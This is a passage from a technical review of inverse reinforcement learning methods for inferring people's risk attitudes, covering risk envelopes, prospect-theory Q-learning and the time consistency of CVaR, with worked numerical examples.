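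The theorem concerns actions, so the limiting envelope may still be larger than the true one. If braking is the worse outcome in every state the analyst can observe, more observations will never reveal the lower end of the driver's range. The analyst would need a different kind of situation, such as one where the driver also incurs a fixed cost of 10 whenever the leader does not brake. Not braking is then the worse outcome for gaps between 1 and 4, so the lower end of the range determines the choice. An observation at a gap of 1.6 would then rule out every weight below 0.2.

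For this reason, *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) slightly overstates the earlier result when it says that Singh and colleagues established identifiability for one period with a known, strictly convex cost. More broadly, the paper describes the identifiability of coherent risk measures in IRL as largely unresolved.

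Singh and colleagues tested the method on an artificial system with a 10-dimensional state, five control inputs and three possible outcomes. They generated the dynamics, the costs and the true envelope at random and computed the optimal actions. The prediction error on 30 separate demonstrations had dropped sharply after 10 sampled states, and the outer approximation closely matched the true envelope after about 20.

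This is fast, but the test was easy. Three outcomes leave only two weights free, and five controls give five first-order equations, so a typical action determines the worst distribution exactly and the cut touches the true envelope. Each action would reveal much less if a driver had only one pedal and faced four possible manoeuvres.

The simulated person also never made a mistake, and a single mistake can ruin the estimate. Suppose the driver's range runs up to 0.4 and the usual gap is 2.2, but the driver is distracted once and leaves a gap of 1.6. The analyst removes every weight above 0.2, and later gaps of 2.2 cannot restore them. If the driver leaves a gap of 3.1 in the same situation, which removes every weight below 0.7, no weights remain. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot restore removed weights and so cannot track a person whose attitude to risk changes during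 the recording.

### Unknown costs

Analysts usually have to estimate the costs as well. Majumdar and colleagues write the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the leader and jerkiness of the controls:

g_i(s, a) = Σ_h θ_h φ_h,i(s, a)

Here φ_h,i is the value of feature h when outcome i occurs, and θ_h is the feature's unknown weight. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, which loses no generality because coherent risk measures are positively homogeneous.

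The first-order conditions now contain products of unknowns, q_i θ_h, so the problem is no longer linear. Majumdar and colleagues replace each product with a new variable z_ih and require these variables to lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The problem is then linear in z, and each observed action rules out part of the space of products. The analyst can predict new actions from the remaining region without separating costs from risk attitude.

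An analyst can separate the outcome weights q_i from the cost weights θ_h by summing their products, z_ih. Since the cost weights sum to one, adding z_ih over all features gives q_i, and adding it over all outcomes gives θ_h. Suppose a driver gives a weight of 0.4 to the leader braking, and the cost weights are 0.7 for distance and 0.3 for jerkiness. The products are 0.28 and 0.12 if the leader brakes, and 0.42 and 0.18 if it does not. Adding 0.28 and 0.12 gives the braking weight of 0.4, and adding 0.28 and 0.42 gives the distance weight of 0.7.

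Many sets of numbers satisfy the linear constraints without being products. The values 0.4 and 0 for braking, with 0.3 and 0.3 for not braking, have the same totals. But they describe a driver who ignores jerkiness when the leader brakes and otherwise cares about it as much as distance, which no single set of cost weights can produce. To exclude such cases, the analyst would have to require the matrix of z values to have rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other. The linear program omits this requirement, which is not convex.

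Singh and colleagues suggest two checks. The estimates of the cost weights from the different corners of the surviving region should lie close together, and the matrix at each corner should be close to rank one. In a simulation with three features and three outcomes, again with noiseless data, the estimates clustered near the true weights after 200 demonstrations.

### Preparing and reacting

People can often correct an action once they see what happens. A driver who has left a small gap can still brake when the lead car does, and a driver who is good at braking late can safely leave a smaller gap. The cost of a gap under each manoeuvre the lead car might make therefore depends on how the driver would respond, but the analyst sees only the response to the manoeuvre it actually made.

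Majumdar and colleagues deal with this by dividing each decision into two phases. The leader picks a manoeuvre at regular intervals and keeps to it in between. In the "prepare" phase, the driver does not yet know the next manoeuvre and moves to a position where they can handle any the leader might pick. In the "react" phase, the driver knows the manoeuvre and responds to it. To simplify, Majumdar and colleagues assume that the driver plans for only one uncertain event at a time, and they support this with studies showing that people do not look far ahead under uncertainty.

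Under this assumption, the driver faces no uncertainty in the react phase, so risk attitude plays no part there. The analyst can therefore estimate the cost weights from these phases with ordinary IRL, then use them to compute the driver's best response to each manoeuvre the leader did not make. Once all the responses are known, a linear program like the one for a single decision gives a cut. In Majumdar and colleagues' implementation, each linear program took about a tenth of a second on a 2015 laptop.

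The drawback is that most of the cost vector comes from the analyst's model. With four manoeuvres, the driver's observed reaction informs one of the four costs, and the other three depend on the estimated cost weights. Chen and colleagues, who use a version of the same method, warn that it depends heavily on how well the analyst recovers the cost function. Any error in the costs will bias the envelope.

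The approach stops working when the driver looks ahead to two or more uncertain events. The driver's best response to a manoeuvre that never happened now includes preparing for the next one, and that preparation depends on the risk envelope the analyst is trying to estimate. The first-order conditions become nonlinear in the unobserved responses. Singh and colleagues conclude that extending the cuts to this case leads to an intractable non-convex problem.

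### Fitting the envelope by maximum likelihood

Singh and colleagues therefore fix the directions of the envelope's faces in advance and estimate how far in each face lies:

U_d = { q in the simplex : n_j · q ≤ b_j − d_j for j = 1, …, M }

The vector n_j gives the direction of face j, and b_j is the largest value of n_j · q over the simplex. When every offset d_j is zero, the envelope is the whole simplex. Increasing d_j moves face j inwards. This model is called semi-parametric because it has a fixed number of parameters but can represent any polytope if the analyst supplies enough directions.

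The driving study had four manoeuvres and used an envelope with eight faces, which set a lower and an upper limit on the weight of each manoeuvre. These limits can represent the expectation, the worst case and CVaR at any level, since CVaR only caps each weight. A mixture of CVaRs at two levels can also limit the combined weight of a pair of manoeuvres. The eight faces cannot express that limit, so the envelope excludes some coherent measures.

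The driver's set of possible actions must also be finite. Singh and colleagues cluster the recorded control inputs and use 15 typical trajectories for the first stage of the plan and 5 for the second. Each trajectory covers a whole stage, so the driver in the model can no longer react to a manoeuvre during the stage in which it occurs.

The value of each trajectory comes from working backwards. At the last stage, it is the risk of that stage's cost under U_d. At earlier stages it is

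V_t(a) = ρ_d( C_t(a) + softmin_a′ V_{t+1}(a′) )

where ρ_d is the risk measure with envelope U_d, and C_t(a) is the uncertain cost of the current stage. V_{t+1} depends on the trajectory chosen so far and on the leader's manoeuvre. This is a nested risk measure, a form that Singh and colleagues adopt to keep evaluations rational over time.

The softmin, softmin f = −log Σ exp(−f), is a smooth substitute for the minimum, which the analyst needs to compute gradients. For two options with costs 2 and 3, it equals 1.69, slightly below the true minimum. In their experiments, Singh and colleagues found it more numerically stable to use the average cost of a person who follows the Boltzmann rule. For the same two options and β = 1, this average is 2.27, which is above the minimum. This version therefore models the driver as expecting to make mistakes later and counting their cost.

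Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of a trajectory is then proportional to exp(−β V₁(a)). The analyst searches for the offsets and cost weights that make the observed trajectories most likely. The search does not include β, so a poorly chosen β will distort the other estimates.

Each evaluation of the model requires solving many small linear programs, since each risk value is a maximum over the envelope. With 15 first-stage trajectories, 4 manoeuvres and 5 second-stage trajectories, the second stage requires 300 linear programs and the first requires 15. A third stage with 5 trajectories would add 6,000, so the method is practical only for short plans.

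The search moves the parameters in small steps that increase the likelihood. Moving a face inwards lowers the risk of an action only when that face determines the worst case. If a face never determines the worst case in the recorded situations, the data provide no information about where it should be. The lower end of the driver's range in the two-outcome example is unknown for the same reason.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the envelope fitted by this method may cut off part of the true one, so it is not guaranteed to be an outer approximation and the convergence theorem does not apply. They also note that the search may stop at a local optimum, because the likelihood is neither convex nor smooth. To avoid points where the gradient does not exist, they move redundant faces inwards by 0.01 and slightly perturb the costs when they are exactly parallel to a face.

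In return, the method can handle mistakes. One gap of 1.6 among many of 2.2 lowers the likelihood of a range that extends to 0.4, but does not rule it out. For human data, this tolerance is probably worth more than the lost guarantees, which depended on perfect behaviour. The driving study provides the evidence that the fit works in practice.

### Choosing which situations to observe

Many observations do not prune the envelope any further. If a driver leaves a gap of 2.2 twice in the same situation, the second observation gives the same cut as the first. Chen and colleagues found that such redundant demonstrations made the original algorithm converge slowly in some runs. They proposed that the learner choose the next situation the person faces, which is possible if, for example, the learner controls the leading car.

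Their method relies on the fact that the direction of a cut depends only on the costs of the outcomes at the observed action. The linear program determines how far in the cut goes, but the learner can compute its direction without solving it. Before each step, the learner considers every available disturbance, such as braking or accelerating, and simulates the cuts that might follow. It does not yet know how the person will act, so it draws actions at random from the permitted range. Each disturbance then receives a score:

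score = −Σ_k E[ cosine similarity between the predicted direction and past direction k ]

The sum includes only past cuts that reduced the envelope. A high score means the disturbance is likely to produce a cut in a new direction. The learner picks each disturbance with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so it picks high-scoring disturbances more often but still tries the others. In one example with three disturbances, the probabilities were 0.51, 0.31 and 0.17.

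Chen and colleagues compared the active version with the original algorithm on six randomly generated systems, each the same size as the one Singh and colleagues tested. They ran each method 30 times on each system for 100 steps and measured errors on 200 separate actions. The active version converged faster and varied less between runs. They report error curves but no overall figure for the improvement. As in the earlier simulations, the person behaved optimally and the learner knew the costs.

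They did not make the same comparison with human drivers, because people tend to change their driving style between runs. Instead, they sampled the leader's manoeuvres from a fixed distribution and checked afterwards whether the active method would have favoured the manoeuvres that led to useful cuts. For one risk-seeking driver, the most important cut came at a stage where the method would have chosen acceleration with probability 0.42, more than either alternative. This is weak support, because the fixed distribution already gave acceleration a probability of 0.4. The published probabilities for that distribution also add up to 1.1, so the 0.4 may be wrong.

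Active selection also creates a problem when people learn the odds from experience. If the learner makes the leading car brake more often to get informative reactions, the driver may come to expect more braking, which would change the envelope while the learner is measuring it. Chen and colleagues assume a fixed envelope, though they acknowledge that people adapt to the disturbances they see.

In later work, Cheng and colleagues let the learner choose the probabilities of the outcomes but limit it to a finite list of candidates, each combining a cost function with a mixture of CVaRs and, for long sequences, a discount factor. The learner then observes the person's best action and gives more weight to the candidates under which that action looks good. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the true candidate is on the list, even randomly chosen probabilities eventually identify it. In simulations,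 carefully chosen probabilities did so much faster.

Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier methods assume people's choices always match their risk preferences. Pruning does assume this, but Singh and colleagues' likelihood fit does not. Liu, Liu and Wei's method asks people to choose between pairs of gambles and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate risk measure, allowing for inconsistent answers. They prove that it converges on the right candidate at a rate of order exp(−cm + O(√(m log m))), where m is the number of questions and c is a positive constant. The candidates can include measures that are not coherent, such as value at risk. But people answering these questions know the odds, so the method measures attitudes to risk without the ambiguity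 that a driver faces.

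## How are prospect-theory parameters recovered from sequential behaviour?

To fit prospect theory's value function, the analyst estimates the exponents for gains and losses and the strength of loss aversion. For a single gamble, the analyst can apply the function directly to the payoffs. In a sequence, most actions bring only a small reward and move the person to a new state, which may be better or worse than expected. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore apply the function to the difference between what happens and what the person expected, and estimate its parameters by gradient descent.

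### Applying the value function to surprises

The method builds on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the values Q(s, a) from experience. After taking action a in state s, the learner receives a reward r, arrives in state s′ and computes the temporal-difference error:

y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The first two terms are what the action turned out to be worth, and the last is what the learner expected. Ordinary Q-learning adds a small fraction η of this surprise to Q(s, a). The risk-sensitive version first passes the surprise through a value function v:

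Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ v(y) − v₀ ]

Here v₀ is the acceptance level, which is zero in all the tests below. Ratliff and Mazumdar take this rule from *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, where Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014) derived it as a model of how people learn from uncertain rewards.

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward but leads with equal probability to a state worth 90 or a state worth 0. Suppose also that there is no discounting and that negative surprises count double, so v(y) is y for gains and 2y for losses. A risk-neutral learner's Q settles at the average, 45. For a loss-averse learner at Q = 45, reaching the better state is a surprise of 45, but reaching the worse one is a surprise of −45 that counts as −90, so Q drifts down. It settles at 30, where the surprises are 60 and −30, and the −30 counts as −60.

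When v acts on the surprise, the reference point is the person's own expectation, which moves as the person learns. A reward of 0 is then a loss for anyone who expected 30. If v applied to the reward r alone, it would have no effect in this example, because r is always zero, and the learner would arrive at 45. Even if the 90 came as an immediate reward, loss aversion would make no difference, because neither 90 nor 0 is a loss. Ratliff and Mazumdar also favour applying v to the surprise because algorithms that transform the rewards tend to converge poorly.

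### The valuation behind the learning rule

Q stops drifting when the average update is zero:

E[ v( r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ) ] = v₀

This equation is a case of a general rule from mathematical finance, the utility-based shortfall. It assigns an uncertain reward Y the value

𝒱(Y) = sup { z : E[ v(Y − z) ] ≥ v₀ }

The value is the highest reference point z against which Y is acceptable on average. If v is continuous and strictly increasing, z is the only solution of E[v(Y − z)] = v₀. With costs in place of rewards, the value is the sure equivalent defined earlier. Replacing Y with r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) gives Q(s, a).

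A linear v gives the ordinary expectation, and an exponential v gives entropic risk. An analyst can therefore fit several of the candidate models with the same algorithm by changing only v.

### Smoothing the curve at the reference point

To fit the model, the analyst has to compute Q for many candidate parameters, and needs to know that the computation will converge. If the transition probabilities are known, the analyst can replace the random update by its average:

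(TQ)(s, a) = Q(s, a) + η E[ v(y) − v₀ ]

Shen and colleagues proved convergence for value functions whose slope always lies between two positive numbers, m and L. If η is at most the smaller of 1 and 1/L, applying T to any two tables of Q-values multiplies the largest difference between them by at most 1 − η(1 − γ)m. T is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting table.

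The standard prospect-theory curve does not satisfy this condition. For gains, it is proportional to y^ζ and its slope to ζy^(ζ−1). When ζ is below 1, the slope grows without limit as the surprise y approaches zero. With ζ = 0.5, it is 5 at a surprise of 0.01 and 50 at a surprise of 0.0001. No finite L bounds the slope from above, so no step size η is small enough. When ζ is above 1, the slope falls to zero as y does, so no positive m bounds it from below. The learner cannot avoid surprises near zero, because accurate expectations produce them.

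The repair is to shift each half of the curve sideways by a small amount ε:

v(y) = k₊ [ (y + ε)^ζ₊ − ε^ζ₊ ] for gains

v(y) = −k₋ [ (−y + ε)^ζ₋ − ε^ζ₋ ] for losses

The curve still passes through zero, but its slope there is now finite and positive (5 when ζ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01). Ratliff and Mazumdar present this smoothed curve as a new value function, but Shen and colleagues had already suggested the same formula as a heuristic in an appendix. For their own data, Shen and colleagues used a short straight segment near zero instead.

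The smoothed curve only approximates the risk sensitivity of the original with the same parameters, though Ratliff and Mazumdar write that the two are the same. The approximation is poor for small surprises. With the values above, a surprise of 1 is worth 0.90 instead of 1, and a surprise of 0.1 is worth 0.23 instead of 0.32. For surprises much smaller than ε, each half of the curve is nearly straight.

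Curves with exponents below 1 also flatten out for very large surprises, so still no positive m holds everywhere. Shen and colleagues solve this by making the curve linear beyond the largest surprise that can occur at the solution, which is 40 if rewards never exceed 1 in size and γ is 0.95. Ratliff and Mazumdar keep the curve unchanged and prove that T is a contraction within a limited range of Q-values, and they show that a suitable range exists for the smoothed prospect curve whatever its parameters.

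For the exponential curve exp(λy), their guarantee covers only small λ. With the same rewards and discount factor, their formula gives a limit of about 0.018, but the simulated agents in their tests had λ between −1 and 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the fits to those agents worked anyway.

### Following the gradient

The analyst knows the rewards and transition probabilities and has a record of states and actions. The unknown parameters θ are k₊, k₋, ζ₊ and ζ₋, and can also include the discount factor γ and the consistency parameter β. The analyst looks for the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely under the Boltzmann rule.

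Gradient descent requires the derivative of Q with respect to θ, which is difficult because Q has no explicit formula. It does satisfy the equation E[v(y)] = v₀, however, and this remains true as θ changes. Writing φ for the derivative of Q and differentiating both sides gives

E[ ∂v/∂θ + v′(y) ( γ φ(s′, a*) − φ(s, a) ) ] = 0

where a* is the best action in s′. The first term is the direct effect of θ on the value function, and the second is its effect on the surprise. Multiplying by η and adding φ(s, a) to both sides gives a fixed-point equation:

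φ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + η E[ ∂v/∂θ + v′(y) ( γ φ(s′, a*) − φ(s, a) ) ]

The right-hand side is again a contraction, so applying it repeatedly converges from any starting guess. The derivative exists for almost all θ, but it may not exist where two actions tie and the best action changes.

In the earlier example, let k be the slope for losses, so that Q is 90/(1 + k). At k = 2, v changes with k at a rate of −30 when luck is bad and 0 when it is good, an average of −15. The average slope of v is 1.5, and the values of the next states are fixed. The equation therefore gives φ = −15/1.5 = −10, which matches the derivative of 90/(1 + k) there.

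The full procedure repeats four steps:

1. Apply T until Q settles for the current parameters.
2. Apply the second map until φ settles.
3. Compute the gradient of the choice probabilities, ∂π(a | s)/∂θ = β π(a | s) [ φ(s, a) − Σ_a′ π(a′ | s) φ(s, a′) ], and from it the gradient of the likelihood.
4. Move θ in the direction that raises the likelihood, and stop when the improvement becomes negligible.

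Suppose the person in the example can also choose a state worth 25 for certain. At k = 2 the uncertain action is worth 30, so the model predicts the person will choose it more than half the time. If the recorded choices are split evenly, the procedure raises k until both options are worth 25, at k = 2.6.

The maps converge too slowly if the step size η is small and diverge if it is large, so Ratliff and Mazumdar raise η while successive tables get closer together and lower it when the tables move apart. The likelihood may have several local peaks, so in the grid-world tests they start from five random sets of parameters and keep the best result.

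When v₀ is zero, doubling both k₊ and k₋ doubles both sides of E[v(y)] = 0 and leaves Q unchanged, so the choices determine only the ratio of the two, which is the degree of loss aversion. The fit also uses the final values of Q, so it describes a person who has finished learning. Shen and colleagues instead fitted the learning itself, trial by trial, in an investment experiment. In that fit, the common scale of k₊ and k₋ matters because it sets how fast the person learns.

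### Tests on simulated agents

Ratliff and Mazumdar first tested the method in a grid world, a standard toy problem where an agent moves from square to square. The agent chooses one of eight directions and moves that way with probability 0.93, and in each of the other seven directions with probability 0.01. Most squares give a reward of 0.1, and some give −0.1. Two kinds of square trap the agent permanently, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with −1. An agent that takes a short route past the −1 trap risks slipping into it.

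They simulated agents with five different attitudes to risk, recorded 1,000 trajectories from each, and fitted the same type of value function that had generated the behaviour. They fixed γ at 0.95 and β at 4. They measured error as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and fitted choice probabilities. An error of 0.01 means that one percentage point of probability is on the wrong actions. The table gives the average error over all squares.

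| Agent | k₋, k₊ | ζ₋, ζ₊ | Standard curve | Smoothed curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.0016 |
| 2 (risk-neutral) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1.1, 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.0022 |
| 4 | 5, 1 | 1.1, 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 5, 1 | 1.5, 0.7 | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.0007 |

The parameters in the table are for the two prospect curves. For the exponential curve, Ratliff and Mazumdar chose values of λ that produced the same five routes. Every fitted model reproduced the agent's most likely route. The smoothed curve did better than the standard one for all five agents, which supports the argument about the reference point. The exponential curve did best, but it has only one parameter to estimate.

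These are errors in predicted choices, not in the parameters. Ratliff and Mazumdar report that the fitted function coincided with the true one for the exponential curve. They make no such claim for the prospect curves, where different combinations of the four parameters might produce nearly the same choices. None of the five agents has both exponents below 1, the pattern that prospect theory attributes to people. Such an agent appears only in a separate test of fitting the wrong curve.

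They varied the number of trajectories up to 10,000 to see how much data the method needs. The error was close to 0.04 n^(−0.54) for n trajectories, so four times as much data roughly halved it. This agrees with their theoretical rate of n^(−1/2). The agent in this test had an exponential value function, which has one unknown parameter rather than four, so the error may not fall at the same rate for the four-parameter model. The theoretical bound is too loose to guide the choice of sample size. By their formula, 1,000 observations of a single state with eight actions guarantee only that the error is at most 0.86 plus the error of the fit, with 95 per cent confidence, on a scale that ends at 1.

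In the second test, a passenger decides whether to order a ride now or wait for the price to fall. The state consists of the time and a surge multiplier of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2. Waiting carries a small fixed penalty. The reward for riding is a satisfaction term that declines with time, minus a fare that depends on the multiplier and the length of the journey. A passenger who is still waiting at the end has to ride.

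Ratliff and Mazumdar took prices and travel times from Uber data for Washington, D.C. They used records taken every three minutes over two weeks in November 2016 to estimate how the price multiplier changes. When the multiplier is at its highest level, it has a 55 per cent chance of staying there at the next interval and a 9 per cent chance of dropping to the lowest. For the journey they report, at 5 a.m., travel times centre on about 40 minutes.

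The passengers, however, are simulated. Ratliff and Mazumdar gave them prospect or exponential value functions, generated their choices and then fitted models to reproduce those choices. Average errors were between 0.006 and 0.013 for the standard prospect curve and about 0.001 for the exponential. One passenger had both exponents below 1, and the method fitted that case about as well as the others. The test shows that the algorithm works when the uncertainty has a realistic structure, but it is not evidence that real passengers choose this way.

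### Probability weights without a weighting function

The method of Ratliff and Mazumdar has no separate function for the decision weights of prospect theory. Shen and colleagues argue that it does not need one, because applying v to the surprise already distorts probabilities. For a gamble with two outcomes, they express the valuation as a weighted average and treat the weight w on the better outcome as its subjective probability. If v₀ is zero and gains and losses have the same exponent ζ, the shortfall equation for the standard curve gives

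w / (1 − w) = [ (k₊/k₋) × p / (1 − p) ]^(1/ζ)

where p is the true probability of the better outcome. Loss aversion lowers w at every p. The exponent either exaggerates the odds or moderates them. Without loss aversion, an exponent of 0.5 squares the odds, so a 10 per cent chance receives a weight of 1.2 per cent. An exponent of 2 takes their square root, and the same chance receives a weight of 25 per cent.

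The usual exponents, which are below 1, therefore underweight small probabilities. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this but say it matches prospect theory for losses. However, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 function overweights a 10 per cent chance of loss, giving it a weight of 0.170. In the example Shen and colleagues plot, with an exponent of 0.5 and losses counting 1.5 times as much as gains, a 10 per cent chance of the worse outcome gets a weight of only 0.027.

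Strong loss aversion can hide the problem. With the 1992 value function, a 10 per cent chance of the worse outcome receives a weight of 0.171, almost exactly what the weighting function would give. But a 50 per cent chance receives 0.715, compared with 0.454 under the weighting function. An analyst who fits this model to someone who overweights all small chances, good and bad, may well obtain exponents above 1. If the analyst interprets these as part of a value function, they would suggest that the person seeks risk on gains and avoids it on losses, when they actually result from how the person treats probabilities.

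### Methods with explicit probability weighting

Tian and colleagues build the weighting function into a game between two players, who have to leave a small room by different doors without colliding. Each player is uncertain only about the other's next move. A level-1 player expects the other to give way, and a level-2 player expects the other to be at level 1. The value of a state is

V(s) = max_a Σ_b π_b ( R(s, a, b) + γ V(s′) )^0.7

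where b is the other player's move and π_b is its decision weight under cumulative prospect theory.

Probability weighting can make players more cautious or bolder. Level-1 players underestimate the high probability that the other player will give way, so they hold back and collide less. Level-2 players overestimate the low probability that the other player will give way, so they push ahead and collide more.

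Here the power curve acts on the reward plus the value of the next state, whereas Ratliff and Mazumdar apply it to the surprise. Without discounting, three certain rewards of 1 are worth 3 in the surprise-based method with v₀ = 0, because a certain outcome produces no surprise once the person has learned it. In the game they are worth 1.96, because the curve compresses the value of future rewards again at every step. The exponent therefore affects the players' patience as well as their attitude to risk.

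The convergence proofs also require every reward to be at least 1, and the proof for the gradients limits the highest reward too. For example, if the lowest reward is 1, the exponent is 0.7 and the discount factor is 0.9, the highest reward can be at most 1.59. A collision earns 1 in this game, so the gradient proof does not cover cases where a crash is far worse than a short delay.

Tian and colleagues estimate 25 reward parameters for each player and the parameter of the weighting function, but not the exponent of the value function. They also infer each player's level of reasoning from the moves. In 100 simulated pairs of trajectories, they identified the level correctly 86 per cent of the time for one player and 92 per cent for the other. The fitted rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a risk-neutral baseline. But the baseline also left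 out the levels of reasoning and treated the other player's path as known, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the risk model.

Kwon and colleagues estimate both the value function and the probability weighting function of prospect theory. Their model has two exponents, a loss-aversion factor, two weighting parameters and the consistency parameter of the Boltzmann rule. They fit it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which draws many sets of parameters and favours those that make the observed choices more likely. The decision weights for a gamble with both gains and losses need not add up to one, so Kwon and colleagues rescale them to a total of one.

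For a sequence of choices, Kwon and colleagues first compute the value of each future state with the ordinary risk-neutral equation. They then apply the prospect-theory value function and decision weights once, to the states that might come next. The modelled person therefore distorts the uncertainty in the current choice but values each future state as though their later choices will be risk-neutral. The model applies the distortion again at the next step, so the person does not behave as the earlier calculation assumed. Kwon and colleagues used this version for a maze game with 17 players, while their main studies concern single choices. They warn that the additional parameters could cause overfitting with little data. Their method also requires the analyst to know the rewards and probabilities in advance.

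## Does a person's risk measure keep its plan as events unfold?

The players in the maze model later choose differently than they had expected to, and many other ways of evaluating risk produce the same mismatch. A plan for a sequence of choices specifies what to do in each situation that may arise, but a person who reaches one of those situations can re-evaluate the rest of the plan. The evaluation is time consistent if the plan that looked best at the start still looks best in each situation they reach. Minimising expected cost is time consistent, but minimising CVaR is not. An analyst who fits CVaR to a sequence of actions therefore has to assume how people act when their original plan no longer looks best.

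### A plan that changes when the coin falls

Suppose a person is about to toss a coin. Tails costs nothing, while heads leads to a choice between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 0 or 6 with equal probability. The person minimises CVaR at α = 0.5, which is the average cost over the worst half of cases.

Before the toss, a plan to gamble has a 25 per cent chance of losing 6, so its CVaR is 0.25 × 6 / 0.5 = 3. A plan to accept the sure loss has a 50 per cent chance of losing 4, and its CVaR is 4, so the person plans to gamble. Once the coin shows heads, the gamble has a 50 per cent chance of losing 6. Its CVaR is now 6, so the person takes the sure loss of 4 instead.

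The plan already allowed for everything the person has learned. At the start, the worst half of the outcomes is everything that can follow heads, so the calculation includes both the gamble's good result and its bad one. After heads, the person again looks at the worst half of what remains, which contains only the loss of 6.

This person uses a static risk measure, one that applies once to the total cost still to come, and reuses it after the toss. Gagne and Dayan (2021) give a similar example in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, with rewards and α = 0.1. A first action gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1. Seen from the start, the worst tenth of cases are those that reach this choice. The gamble averages 0.7 across those cases, so the person plans to take it.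 Once the person reaches the choice, the worst tenth of the gamble is the loss of 2, so they prefer the sure 0.

### Ruszczyński's result

A nested risk measure avoids the reversal by replacing the last stage with a single number and then evaluating the stage before it. In the coin example, with CVaR at 0.5 at both stages, the gamble has a CVaR of 6 after heads, so the person will take the sure cost of 4. Before the toss, planning to take the sure cost gives an even chance of 0 or 4, which has a CVaR of 4. Planning to gamble gives an even chance of 0 or 6, which has a CVaR of 6. The person therefore prefers the sure cost both before the toss and after heads.

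Andrzej Ruszczyński showed in 2010 that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent evaluation has this nested form. Fan and Ruszczyński (2014) restate the result in *Process-Based Risk Measures and Risk-Averse Control of Discrete-Time Systems* and define time consistency precisely. Suppose there is a rule at each time for evaluating the sequence of costs from then on. The rules are time consistent if, whenever two sequences have the same cost today and the first is no riskier than the second in any situation tomorrow, the first is also no riskier today. The coin example violates this condition because the gamble is riskier than the sure cost after heads and equally risky after tails, but less risky beforehand.

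The theorem also requires that a cost known today simply adds to the total risk. The rules then satisfy both requirements exactly when there are one-step measures ρ_t such that

R_t(C_t, …, C_T) = C_t + ρ_t( R_{t+1}(C_{t+1}, …, C_T) )

Each ρ_t must give zero risk to a zero cost and must never fall when costs rise. It need not be coherent.

If two futures have equal risk in every situation tomorrow, applying the definition in both directions gives them equal risk today. We can therefore replace any future with a single cost tomorrow equal to its risk without changing today's risk. Today's risk then depends on the future only through tomorrow's risk, as in the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds and ρ_t never falls when costs rise, today's evaluation preserves tomorrow's ranking.

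Some static measures already have this form. For entropic risk, the logarithm of the later stage cancels the exponential of the earlier one, so evaluating the total at once gives the same answer as evaluating it in stages. In the coin example, a person with entropic risk gambles whenever λ is below 0.24, both before and after the toss. Among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of costs, however, only the expectation and the worst case equal their own nested versions. Shapiro and Li (2026) cite this result in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* and point out that it rules out CVaR at every level between these two.

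They add that nesting does not fully guarantee consistent choices when a measure ignores some outcomes. Suppose that tails costs 10 instead of nothing. At α = 0.5, the worst half is now tails, so nested CVaR is 10 whatever the person plans to do after heads. Before the toss, a plan to gamble after heads is therefore as good as any other, but the person will still abandon it if heads comes up.

### What nesting costs

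Nested CVaR assigns the plan to gamble a value of 6, although the chance of losing 6 is only 25 per cent. If a single draw decided the outcome, with the same 25 per cent chance of loss, the value would be 3. The person's evaluation therefore depends on the number of steps in which the uncertainty is resolved, as well as on the odds and amounts.

The effect can become extreme over several steps. Gagne and Dayan extend their example with a chain of transitions, each with probability 0.1, that ends in a loss of 5 with an overall probability of 1 in 10,000. At α = 0.1, the nested calculation treats the worst tenth of outcomes at each stage as certain, so the loss still counts as 5 at the start. The nested planner then accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid it. In a static calculation at the same α, the loss of 5 contributes only 0.005.

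Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, found that managers felt nested measures could be "overly conservative", because risks compound over time. Iancu et al. also object that a nested measure has no immediate relation to the measure the analyst started with. In the coin example, no single per-stage α reproduces both static values at α = 0.5. A per-stage α of 0.71 gives the gamble its static value of 3, but it values the plan to accept the sure cost at 2.8 instead of its static value of 4. A nested α of 0.5 applies to one step at a time, so it doesn't mean that the person attends to the worst half of all possible outcomes over the whole horizon.

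Iancu and colleagues argue that applying a measure repeatedly can also produce a lower figure than applying it once. Suppose that a fair coin is tossed, where heads means a certain loss of 5 and tails means a 10 per cent chance of losing 10. Static CVaR at 0.5 is 5.5, because the worst half of outcomes includes the rare loss of 10. Nested CVaR first values tails at 2. Heads is then the worse half, so the final figure is 5 and tails does not affect it. A nested model can therefore fail to capture a person's fear of a rare disaster when the disaster lies on a branch that looks good overall.

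### Who carries out the plan

Gagne and Dayan distinguish three variants of CVaR, each of which gives a different model of a person. In the precommitted form, the person evaluates the risk once, at the start, and keeps to the plan. In the fixed form, named for its constant α, the person applies the same α at each stage to whatever lies ahead and may reverse the earlier plan. The third is the nested form.

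A committed person need not be stubborn or even remember the plan. It is enough to change α in the right way after each event. If an event has probability p, and probability q under the worst-case distribution that determined the original evaluation, the new level is

α′ = α × q / p

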